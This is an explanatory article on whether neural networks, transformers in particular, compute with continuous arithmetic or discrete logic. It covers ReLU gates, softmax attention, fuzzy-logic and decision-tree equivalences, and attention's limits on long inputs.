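# Do neural networks compute with soft arithmetic or with discrete logic?

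## What operations does a neural network perform, and what would it mean for it to use logic?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of arithmetic steps. These steps combine numbers from the input, such as a photograph or a sentence, with numbers called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017.

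A neural network computes almost entirely by adding, multiplying, exponentiating (raising a fixed number to a power) and taking the larger of two numbers. This can be called soft arithmetic, because quantities vary continuously and a small change in the input usually makes a small change in the output. Discrete logic has only two values, true and false, and combines them with AND, OR, NOT and IF. Ordinary software uses discrete logic explicitly, but a network's code contains almost none. Trained networks still close brackets, follow grammar and add long numbers, which are tasks people describe with rules.

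### One unit

The smallest working part of a network is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Its output is max(0, w·x + b), where w·x is the sum of the products and b is the bias. The function max(0, x) is known as ReLU, and a unit's output on a given input is its activation.

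A unit with weights 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 1 computes 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5 on the inputs 3 and 1, so its activation is 0.5. If the second input rises to 1.1, the activation falls to 0.3. If the second input rises to 2, the sum is −1.5 and the activation is zero, and raising that input further doesn't change it. So even a single unit responds gradually over one range of inputs and not at all over another.

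### One layer of a transformer

A transformer combines many such sums with attention, an operation that moves information between words. *A Full Description of an LLM*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces the numbers through Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model whose 405 billion weights anyone can download. Newer models outperform it, but its architecture is simple and fully public.

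The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 128,256. It looks up each token's vector, here a list of 16,384 numbers, in a table. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at every position in the text, so the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

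Attention comes first in each layer. An attention head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query at the position receiving information, and a key and a value at each position that might supply it. The match between query and key sets how much of each value the head moves to the receiving position. Llama has 128 heads in every layer. A mask limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions, because the model's task is to predict what comes next.

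The Llama page gives a small example. The query is (−1, 1, −2), and two positions have the keys (1, 2, −1) and (−2, 1, 1). Multiplying the query's entries by the matching entries of each key and adding the products gives scores of 3 and 1. Raising 2 to those powers gives 8 and 2, and dividing each by their total of 10 gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Mixing the two positions' values, (0, 3, 1, 2) and (2, −2, 0, 1), in those proportions gives (0.4, 2.0, 0.8, 1.8). The middle step, called softmax, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so that the shares are positive and sum to one. A real model uses the number e, about 2.718, instead of 2, and first divides the scores by the square root of the key's length. Together, these changes would make the shares about 0.76 and 0.24.

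The head's result goes through one more set of weights and into the residual stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately. It computes many units from the vector (53,248 in Llama) and combines their activations into a new vector of the original length, which is also added to the residual stream. After 126 such layers, a last set of weights turns the vector into 128,256 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

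Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the workings of networks, give the standard equations. In simplified form they show where each operation occurs:

| Step | What the network computes | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key score | q·k / √d | multiplication, addition |
| Attention shares | softmax of the scores | exponentiation, addition, division |
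| Weighted average | each share times its value, summed | multiplication, addition |
| MLP layer | W₂ max(0, W₁h + b₁) + b₂ | multiplication, addition, maximum |
| Residual stream | h + the layer's output | addition |
| Logits | final weights times h | multiplication, addition |
| Probabilities | softmax of the logits | exponentiation, addition, division |

Here d is the length of a key, h is the vector in the residual stream, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights and biases. The table leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each step using a square root and another division. Elhage and colleagues also leave it out, because it merges into the neighbouring weights except for a variable scaling factor.

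Llama's MLP layers use SwiGLU instead of ReLU. In SwiGLU, each unit multiplies one weighted sum by a smoothed version of ReLU applied to another, and the smoothing involves an exponential. Engineers adopted SwiGLU because it did better in trials, and its inventor offered no explanation for the improvement.

### The same job in explicit logic

A programmer predicting the next word with handwritten rules might write: IF the last word is "Barack" AND the text is in English, THEN output "Obama". Each condition is either true or false. If either is false, the computer skips the instruction, however close the text came to meeting the condition.

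The transformer instead adds up contributions to the logit for "Obama". Elhage and colleagues point out that the vector for "Barack", passed directly along the residual stream to the final weights, raises this logit by itself. Attention heads and MLP layers add their own positive or negative amounts, and the other 128,255 tokens all keep some probability, however small. Apart from the token table, most of Llama's weights are used in the arithmetic for every token.

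People wrote some discrete steps into the system. The table lookup is exact, the mask blocks later positions completely, and a few lines of ordinary code pick one token from the final probabilities. Many newer models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network scores several MLP blocks and runs only the best-scoring ones. This is a real conditional branch inside the network, although soft arithmetic produces the scores that determine which blocks run.

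### Three different claims

"Neural networks compute with soft arithmetic" can mean that a network's parts are sums, products, exponentials and maximums, with no AND, OR or IF among them. Apart from the exceptions just given, this is true by construction, and anyone can check it by reading the code.

The claim that a neural network uses logic can also be about the procedure that training has produced. In this sense, a network uses logic if, on the way from input to output, it computes intermediate values that behave as true or false and combines them as a logical rule would. Testing this requires experiments on the trained network, because the code is the same whether the weights are trained or random.

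It can also be a claim that a list of rules, or a set of equations, is the most useful description of what the network does. How useful a description is depends on how accurate and short it is, and on what someone wants to do with it.

The claim about procedure is meaningful only if there is a test for whether a network carries out a given piece of logic. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose one and illustrate it with a tiny network. The task is to determine, from four inputs that are each 0 or 1, whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. Three XNOR gates, which output true when their two inputs are equal, can solve it. The network solves it with nine ReLU units. The first two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), so both are 0 when the first pair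 is equal, and one of them is 1 when it is not. Two more units do the same for the second pair. The remaining five turn these results into an output of 0 if the two answers agree and 0.01 if they do not.

Geiger and colleagues require the inner steps to match as well as the outputs, because many different procedures give the same outputs. We can test whether the steps match by changing them and comparing the effects. On the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair is equal, the second is not, and the network's output is 0.01. If we overwrite the first two units with 1 and 0, the activations they would have if the first pair differed, the output drops to 0. The three gates behave in the same way. If we force the first gate to "different", both pairs count as different, so the answers agree. When all such replacements have matching effects, the network implements the gates, even though no single part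 of the network is a gate.

Trained networks are less tidy than this hand-built one. Geiger and other collaborators had earlier trained a network on a version of the same task and found no groups of units that matched the gates. They found a match once they rotated the space of activations so that each new axis combined many units. A rotation is a mild adjustment, but it raises the question of how much adjustment to allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if there is no limit on the translation between them. Saying that a network uses logic is therefore empty without a restriction on which translations are allowed.

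Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that an account of the procedure is worth having if it predicts what the network will do on inputs that nobody used to find it. They cite work on a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers. Researchers who had located the relevant inner values, using only linear translations, could better predict how the model would handle the question in an unfamiliar form, such as with a different currency. This seems the right test, since a contrived translation is unlikely to pass it.

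Usefulness is a looser standard, and it can favour an account that is slightly wrong. Suppose a network agrees with the three gates in all cases but one. A more complicated scheme that includes the exception would fit perfectly, but the plain gates may predict new cases better, and they let us call the exception an error. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) extends this point to human thought, using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries out the procedure. Symbolic rules can correctly describe the problem even if the procedure only approximates them and contains no symbols. However, Barez and colleagues note recent doubts about whether every meaningful computation inside a network can be faithfully described in human language.

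### Why the parts do not settle the procedure

The fact that a neural network only adds and multiplies doesn't show that it can't be using logic. The chips that run neural networks do their arithmetic with logic gates. As MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) explains in its course on computer design, multiplying two one-digit binary numbers takes one AND gate. Multiplying two four-digit binary numbers takes sixteen AND gates and some rows of adders, which are also made of gates. Every product in Llama's 126 layers therefore uses many AND gates. If the parts were enough to settle the question, these gates would prove that Llama runs on discrete logic.

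Engineers build a computer's discrete logic gates from transistors, whose voltages vary continuously. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) describes how they do this. Any voltage below one threshold counts as 0, any voltage above a higher threshold counts as 1, and voltages in between have no guaranteed interpretation. Each component's output must meet stricter limits than its input, so a little noise on the wire does no harm. Each component therefore restores the signal to a proper 0 or 1, which keeps small errors from accumulating as the signal passes from one component to the next.

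The list of operations a network performs depends on the level of description. According to *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026), each processor block on Nvidia's B200 chip can do 8,192 matrix-multiplication operations per clock tick but only 16 exponentials. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for computing attention on such chips that reduces this bottleneck by approximating 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials in each row with a cubic polynomial, which needs mainly multiplications and additions. The result is still a close approximation of the softmax, but the chip performs fewer exponential operations to compute it.

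Knowing all of a system's parts and connections may not reveal the procedure it follows. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. They had the full wiring diagram, down to the transistor. They disabled parts to see what failed and charted which transistors responded to what. Some transistors looked as selective as cells in the sensory cortex, but the analysis did not recover the chip's instruction set or what the chip was computing. The methods were at fault, because the chip's designers had given it a well-defined instruction set.

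The arithmetic in a network also doesn't determine what its computation is about. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a network's arithmetic to the ones and zeros that encode a photograph of flowers. Concluding that the picture is numerical because its encoding is would be a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must share the character of its parts. Similarly, a sum of products can represent "this word is a verb" or "these two shapes match". The comparison only answers the objection that arithmetic can't represent such things, and gives no reason to think that any particular network does represent them.

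*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), which concerns the brain, argues that a system's levels constrain one another, so a system with no components that implement logic gates cannot be a standard stored-program computer. Defenders of symbolic thought reply with the idea of a virtual machine, in which a continuous system may be organised so that its states, described at a higher level, correspond cleanly to discrete ones. For a neural network, much of this dispute depends on whether weighted sums and cut-offs can implement logic gates. They can for XNOR, since nine ReLU units are enough to build three XNOR gates.

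## Can weighted sums and cut-offs carry out AND, OR and IF?

Weighted sums and cut-offs can carry out AND, OR and IF exactly, as long as true is exactly 1 and false is exactly 0. The idea comes from neuroscience, where *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) described networks of simplified nerve cells and proved that their behaviour matches expressions in logic.

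In McCulloch and Pitts's model, a neuron either fires or stays silent at each time step. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired one step earlier and none of its inhibitory inputs did. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes AND if it needs both to fire, and OR if it needs only one. A neuron with an excitatory input A and an inhibitory input B computes "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that expressions built from these operations and a time delay can describe any network without loops, and that every such expression has a network that carries it out.

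They applied the method to an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but cold if the contact lasts longer. In their design, the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor was active on both of the last two steps.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons' thresholds shift after use and that learning permanently changes the network. They showed that a fixed network could imitate a changing one, but they did not regard this formal equivalence as "a factual explanation" of what neurons do.

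### Building gates from ReLU units

A unit in a modern network outputs a number instead of firing, but it can still work as a logic gate. *Logical Activation Functions* (Lowe, Earle and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which AND and OR differ only in the bias. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then x + y − 1.5 is positive only when both are 1, and x + y − 0.5 is positive when at least one of them is 1.

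To feed one gate into another, it helps to have outputs of exactly 0 or 1. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) achieves this with ReLU units. NOT x is max(0, 1 − x), and AND and OR are as in this table, which also gives XOR (true when exactly one input is true):

| Gate | Formula | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
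| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | max(0, x + y) − 2·max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For example, when both inputs are 1, the two units in the XOR formula produce 2 and 1, and 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. AND extends to any number of inputs. For k inputs, the unit adds them up and subtracts k − 1.

XOR needs two units because no single weighted sum with one cut-off can compute it. Suppose ax + by exceeded a cut-off t exactly when XOR is true. XOR is false when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It is true when only one input is 1, so a and b must each exceed t. Their sum must then exceed t too, which makes the answer for 1 and 1 "true" when it should be "false". *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, an illustrated blog post, points out that a single weighted sum with one cut-off can compute 14 of the 16 possible two-input gates. The exceptions are XOR and its opposite,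 XNOR.

Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, give a formula for "if c then x else y":

max(0, x + c − 1) + max(0, y − c)

Here c is 0 or 1, while x and y can be any numbers from 0 to 1. With x = 0.8 and y = 0.4, setting c to 1 gives max(0, 0.8) + max(0, −0.6) = 0.8, which is x. Setting c to 0 gives max(0, −0.2) + max(0, 0.4) = 0.4, which is y. The formula subtracts 1 from the unwanted branch, and ReLU turns the result into zero. If y could be as large as 3, the formula would need to subtract a larger constant. The network computes both branches every time.

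Yang and colleagues also show that one layer of ReLU units can compute any logical rule on m inputs. The layer has one unit for each row of the rule's truth table, which lists every combination of inputs. With three inputs, the unit for the row 1, 0, 1 is max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), which is 1 for that combination and 0 for the other seven. The output adds the units for the rows where the rule is true. This takes 2ᵐ units, or about a million for 20 inputs, although networks can often fit many gates into far fewer units.

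Researchers have used such gates to build networks with known behaviour. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) describes a transformer that executes programs written in its prompt and uses these gates to help check whether the program should jump to another instruction. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) describes a method that learns a logical circuit from examples and then converts it into a ReLU network. The circuit and the network agree on every input made of 0s and 1s, but the paper does not claim that other inputs have a logical meaning.

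These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Lowe and colleagues trained very small networks, with layers of four and two units, to judge whether the number of positive inputs among four was odd or even. A network whose units directly computed an approximate XNOR learned to classify every combination correctly. The same network with ReLU units reached only 60 per cent accuracy. Larger ReLU networks did better, but their weights did not form a similarly simple pattern. The inputs in this experiment were not limited to 0 and 1, so the task was harder for ReLU units than reproducing a truth table.

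### Values between true and false

Nothing in a network's code keeps activations at 0 or 1. With x = 0.8 and y = 0.4 again, a condition of c = 0.5 makes the IF formula return max(0, 0.3) + max(0, −0.1) = 0.3. This is lower than both x and y, while an even mixture of the two would be 0.6. Even if x and y are both 0.6, a condition of 0.5 gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 rather than 0.6.

Small errors also grow. The AND formula turns two inputs of 0.9 into 0.8. With ten inputs of 0.9 it gives 9 − 9 = 0, the same result as when one input is false (0) and the rest are true (1). The gates on a computer chip remove such errors.

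These outputs are correct in the many-valued logic developed by the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, where a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. "The pressure dropped a little" might be true to degree 0.7. In this logic, NOT a is 1 − a, a AND b is max(0, a + b − 1), and a OR b is min(1, a + b), which is another way of writing the OR formula in the table. AND adds up how far each statement falls short of full truth, so if two statements are each true to degree 0.9, their conjunction is true to degree 0.8.

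The IF formula is Łukasiewicz's version of "(c and x) or (not c and y)". In the example, "c and x" is true to degree 0.3 and "not c and y" to degree 0, so the whole formula is true to degree 0.3. Unlike in ordinary logic, repeating a statement can weaken it. For example, if a is true to degree 0.5, "a and a" is true to degree 0.

Logics that allow degrees of truth are called fuzzy logics, and they don't all define AND the same way. One common definition takes the smaller of the two values, so 0.9 AND 0.9 gives 0.9 and errors don't build up. All of them give the same result when every input is 0 or 1, so we can't tell from a gate's truth table how it handles the values in between.

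*Towards Fast and Understandable Computations* (Alvarez, Urenda and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single unit can compute AND in only one way. The proof assumes only that AND gives the same result when its inputs swap places, that "false and b" is 0, and that "true and b" is b. Because the inputs can swap places, they must have equal weights, so the output depends only on the sum a + b. Setting a to 0 shows that the output is 0 for every sum from 0 to 1, and setting a to 1 shows that it then rises in step with the sum, reaching 1 at a sum of 2. The only function that fits is max(0, a + b − 1).

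A similar argument shows that min(1, a + b) is the only OR the unit can compute. In both cases the unit must use ReLU or an equivalent, such as a shifted or flipped ReLU. If the network can also add a weighted sum of the inputs to the unit's output, it can compute the smaller or the larger of a and b as well. The smaller, for example, is b − max(0, b − a).

The connection extends from single units to whole networks. In *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026) proved that ReLU networks whose weights are fractions or whole numbers have the same expressive power as Rational Pavelka logic, and they gave a procedure for translating in each direction. Rational Pavelka logic is Łukasiewicz's logic with an added constant for every fraction between 0 and 1, such as a statement that is always true to degree 1/3. Łukasiewicz's logic alone is not enough because it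 lacks these constants, which represent the network's weights and biases.

Translating networks into formulas requires rescaling the activations, since they can be negative or larger than 1. An activation v between −k and k becomes the truth value (k + v)/2k. If k is 10, an activation of 3 becomes 0.65 and an activation of 0 becomes 0.5. The 0.65 is a rescaled activation, so it doesn't mean that the network represents some statement as 65 per cent true. The procedure also clears the fractions from the weights and replaces multiplication by a whole number with repeated addition, which makes the formulas longer.

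ReLU networks of this kind are therefore logical formulas in a precise sense, but that sense concerns what they can express. It does not make them easier to understand. Heiman and colleagues call it "debatable" whether fuzzy logic is easy for people to process.

### Units that act almost like switches

A unit can behave like an all-or-nothing neuron if the weighted sum of its inputs rarely falls near its cut-off. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, explains this with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any weighted sum z into a number between 0 and 1. The output changes gradually when z is near 0. When z is far below or far above 0, the output stays almost exactly at 0 or 1, which is called saturation.

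Larger weights make a sigmoid unit act more like a switch. A unit that applies the sigmoid to x + y − 1.5 outputs 0.62 for inputs of 1 and 1, and 0.38 for 1 and 0. Multiplying the weights and bias by 20 changes these outputs to 0.99995 and 0.00005. Inputs of 0.9 and 0.9 now give 0.998, so the unit brings a slightly wrong signal closer to 1, as the gates on a chip do. But some inputs remain ambiguous. For example, 0.75 and 0.75 still give 0.5.

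A ReLU unit is flat only on one side, where its output is zero, but two of them together can be flat on both sides. For example, 5·max(0, c − 0.4) − 5·max(0, c − 0.6) is 0 when c is below 0.4 and 1 when c is above 0.6, with a steep slope in between. If the condition c in the IF formula passes through this pair of units first, a condition of 0.7 becomes 1 and the formula returns x. Without that step, the formula would return 0.5 instead of 0.8 when x = 0.8 and y = 0.4.

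Larger weights make the slope steeper but never turn it into a jump. As Yang and colleagues explain, a ReLU network's output is always continuous, so the network can only approximate an exact test such as "is x greater than 0?" The approximation is perfect if no input falls on the slope. Computer chips rely on the same condition for their voltages.

Saturation makes training harder. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output, and in a saturated unit that effect is close to zero. Lowe and colleagues call this the sigmoid's main disadvantage. Engineers now seldom use the sigmoid between layers, but they still commonly use it to control how much of another signal passes through.

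Boleda argues that language models use both gradual and nearly discrete processing. In one of her examples, researchers changed the activation of a single neuron in an older translation network while the network processed the word "supported", and the French translation changed from the past tense to the present. This is good evidence that the neuron helps to control tense, but a neuron with many possible values could do that as well as one with only two states. Boleda counts processing as nearly discrete if a small part of the network handles one piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way, which doesn't require that part to be saturated. To show that the neuron has only two states, one would also have to check how often its activation takes intermediate values and how the network behaves when that happens.

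### Every ReLU network is also a set of IF rules

Another exact way to turn a ReLU network into logic is to treat each unit as an IF rule that either passes on its weighted sum (on) or outputs zero (off). Once we know which units are on, only weighted sums remain, and these combine into a single linear formula. Inputs that turn on the same units form a linear region, and the network applies the same formula to all of them.

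The two-unit IF formula has four such regions:

| | y is greater than c | y is not greater than c |
|---|---|---|
| **x + c is greater than 1** | x + y − 1 | x + c − 1 |
| **x + c is not greater than 1** | y − c | 0 |

The earlier example, with c = 0.5, x = 0.8 and y = 0.4, belongs in the top right cell, which gives 0.3. These rules are correct for every input, but an exact set of rules can make it hard to see the purpose of even a two-unit network. "If c then x else y" is far easier to understand, though it is accurate only when c is 0 or 1.

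*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one without loops) has an exactly equivalent decision tree. A decision tree is a nested series of if-then-else tests, and each path through this one ends in a linear formula. Unlike the tests in a typical handwritten rule, each of these may involve many input features at once, as *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) notes. For example, a test might be whether 0.3 times one pixel minus 1.2 times another, plus hundreds of similar terms, is greater than zero.

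Much of the arithmetic also remains at the ends of the paths. *Neural networks with linear threshold activations* (2021) explains that networks of all-or-nothing units give a fixed answer in each region. In a ReLU network, each region instead has a formula whose answer usually varies with the input. The formulas of neighbouring regions agree where they meet, so crossing a boundary changes how the output responds to the input but doesn't make the output jump.

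The number of rules is a bigger obstacle. Each of n units can be on or off, so there are up to 2ⁿ patterns. Ten units allow 1,024. For a single ReLU layer as wide as Llama's MLP layers, the maximum number of patterns has 16,030 digits.

Many of these patterns never occur. In the XOR formula, x + y − 1 cannot be positive unless x + y is, so only three of the four patterns are possible. A layer of 100 units with two inputs has at most 5,051 regions, compared with about 10³⁰ conceivable patterns. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) uses this fact to build trees with only the needed branches. If the numbers of layers, inputs and outputs stay fixed, the size of the tree grows as a power of the layer width instead of exponentially. This helps with a small controller that reads a few sensors, but it helps little with a layer that has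 thousands of inputs, because the power rises with the number of inputs.

The network is usually a shorter description than the equivalent tree, because many branches use the same units. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, studied a related kind of network and found that M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ endpoints. Writing out such a tree would mean repeating the shared tests and weights many times.

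The equivalence is also limited to stacks of ReLU layers. A full transformer has no finite tree of this kind because softmax produces curves instead of straight pieces. The equivalence holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so the existence of the tree is not evidence that training has produced a logical procedure.

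## What do exponentials and maximums do in a transformer?

Exponentials and maximums let a transformer select some numbers over others. ReLU takes the exact maximum of a number and zero. Softmax uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into weights, which can range from an even split to almost all the weight on one score. Because softmax is curved, a full transformer has no finite decision tree.

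The scores 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the scores by ten gives 20, 10 and 0, and the top share rises to 0.99995. Only the gaps between scores affect the shares, because adding the same amount to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor. The top share is about 2.7 times the second when their scores differ by 1, and about 22,000 times the second when they differ by 10.

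Engineers control this with a temperature, T, by which they divide the scores before exponentiating them. Multiplying the scores by ten is the same as setting T to 0.1. A related formula, log-sum-exp, gives a soft version of the maximum itself. For any n scores x,

max ≤ T·log Σ exp(x/T) ≤ max + T·log n

where log is the natural logarithm. The lower bound holds because the sum includes the exponential of the largest score, and the other terms only add to it. The upper bound holds because none of the n terms is larger than that one. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the numbers are:

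| Temperature | Shares | Log-sum-exp | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 12.02 | 12.99 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 | 2.000005 | 2.11 |

As T approaches zero, so does T·log n, and log-sum-exp becomes the ordinary maximum. Each softmax share is the rate at which log-sum-exp rises as the corresponding score rises. In the limit, the highest score gets a share of 1 and the rest get 0, unless there is a tie for highest. An attention head that selects in this all-or-nothing way uses hard attention, while one with ordinary softmax uses soft attention.

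Log-sum-exp also appears outside attention. At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits. The log-sum-exp of 0 and x is a smooth version of ReLU, and it approaches max(0, x) as the temperature approaches zero.

### Adding logits and adding probabilities

Softmax also makes a transformer combine evidence by multiplying odds. The odds between two tokens (the ratio of their probabilities) equal e raised to the difference between their logits. If an attention head adds 1.1 to one token's logit, the odds in that token's favour triple, because e^1.1 is about 3. If an MLP layer adds another 1.1, they triple again. If there are only two tokens and they start out equally likely, the favoured token's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9.

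Adding logits therefore multiplies odds, which has a different effect from adding probabilities. Suppose one part of a network favours capital cities and another favours French cities:

| | Paris | London | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a capital | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Evidence for a French city | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Logits added | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Probabilities averaged | 0.49 | 0.255 | 0.255 |

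Adding the logits acts like a soft AND, because only Paris scores well on both conditions. Averaging the probabilities acts like a soft OR, because London and Lyon each keep a quarter of the total for meeting one condition. The AND is soft because strong evidence for one condition can make up for a lack of evidence for the other. For example, a token that receives +10 and −2 beats one that receives +3 and +3. This trade-off matters for how language models recall facts.

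A single attention head both multiplies and adds. The score between a query and a key is a sum, and softmax exponentiates it, so a key that matches the query in two respects gets a weight proportional to the product of two exponentials. The head then adds the value vectors from all positions, each multiplied by its share of the attention. If two positions hold the same value vector and get shares of 0.4 and 0.3, that vector has a total weight of 0.7 in the output. When all the scores are equal, the head averages the value vectors, which a network can use for counting.

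### Why a fixed lead stops being enough

The small shares that softmax gives to the losers add up. If one item leads n − 1 equal rivals by a margin of m, its share is

1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−m))

When one item scores 5 higher than each of the others, softmax gives it 0.94 of the attention weight among 10 items, 0.60 among 100 and 0.13 among 1,000. Hard attention would give it all the weight in each case. To keep the item's share at 0.94, its margin must increase by about 2.3 each time the number of items grows tenfold.

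A transformer can't increase the margin without limit. Veličković et al. (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that every softmax head in a standard transformer must spread its attention thinly once the text is long enough. Because the vocabulary is finite, the layers are continuous, and attention only averages its inputs, the scores stay within fixed limits however long the text is. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, no item's share of the attention can exceed e^(δ/T)/n, where T is the softmax temperature and n is the number of items. This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows.

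The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens. Veličković and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, on about 4,000 tokens of code. The average across heads was 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other. A head with a gap of 5.7 can give any one of 4,000 tokens at most about 7 per cent of its attention. But the widest gap in Gemma 7B was 32.7, and a head with that gap could stay sharp over any realistic input length.

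Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its properties. The sets used in training had at most 16 items. The network was right 98.6 per cent of the time on 16 items, 53.8 per cent on 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on 16,384. As the sets grew, the head's attention went from a clear peak on the largest item to a nearly even spread.

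Setting the temperature to zero after training would make the choice sharp but some answers worse. On large sets the wrong item sometimes gets the highest score, and soft attention still keeps some weight on the right one. Training with hard attention from the start is also difficult, because hard choices, like saturated sigmoid units, provide little gradient to learn from. Veličković and colleagues instead lowered the temperature when a head's attention was too spread out. This raised accuracy to only 57.7 per cent on 1,024 items and 14.0 per cent on 16,384.

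### Remembering one bit

Attention can make errors even when a task requires remembering only one bit. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences built from three instructions, "write", "read" and "ignore", each followed by a 0 or a 1. The bit after "read" must repeat the bit after the most recent "write". For example, "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read" must be followed by 0. An ordinary program can do this task with one stored variable and an IF statement.

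On average, 80 per cent of the instructions in the training sequences were "ignore". Liu and colleagues then tested the models on sparse sequences, with 98 per cent "ignore", and dense ones, with 10 per cent. Their standard transformer, with six layers and 19 million weights, made occasional errors on both, and its error rate varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random choices. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory, made no errors in any of 100 runs, even though it was trained on a twentieth as much data.

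Dilution can explain errors on sparse sequences, where the last "write" may be hundreds of symbols back, but it poorly explains errors on dense sequences, where the last "write" is usually close. Liu and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for spread-out attention, which cut errors by about a factor of ten. But hard selection helps only when the right item has the highest score, and some of the sharpened heads concentrated their attention on the wrong "write".

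Across 10,625 trained transformers, adding sparse and dense sequences to the training data reduced errors far more than any other remedy. Even then, only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors. Liu and colleagues suggested that similar glitches cause some of the factual errors of large language models, but did not test this.

A theoretical result may explain why finding the latest "write" is difficult. Hard attention needs a rule for ties, such as choosing the leftmost or the rightmost of the top-scoring positions. In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) studied transformers with limited numerical precision whose only information about position is the mask that hides later tokens. They proved that leftmost hard attention can express exactly the rules built from AND, NOT and "at some earlier position". Li and Cotterell had shown the same for soft attention. Rightmost hard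 attention can express more, including "the most recent write".

Under these assumptions, soft attention corresponds exactly to a kind of discrete logic that is too weak for the flip-flop task. But most real transformers receive information about position, and Liu and colleagues showed that two layers can solve the task. The errors in their experiments therefore come from the weights that training finds, and Jerad and colleagues can at most explain why good weights are hard to find.

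In most current models, the adjustment for position depends only on how far apart two tokens are. *PaTH Attention* (2025) describes a method in which it also depends on the tokens in between, so an intervening "write" can change how well an earlier one matches the query. This makes the relevant "write" easier to find. With one layer and two heads, the method cut the error rate on sparse sequences from 40.3 per cent to 0.0001 per cent. PaTH still uses softmax, so soft attention can perform this task almost perfectly when the scores favour the right position.

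### Keeping attention sharp on longer inputs

Since the margin needed grows with the logarithm of n, one remedy is to multiply the scores by that logarithm. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) proposed multiplying them by s·log n, where s is learned in training. If s is 0.43, the multiplier is about 1 for 10 items and 3 for 1,000. A margin of 5 among 1,000 items then acts like a margin of about 15, which raises the leader's share from 0.13 to 0.9996.

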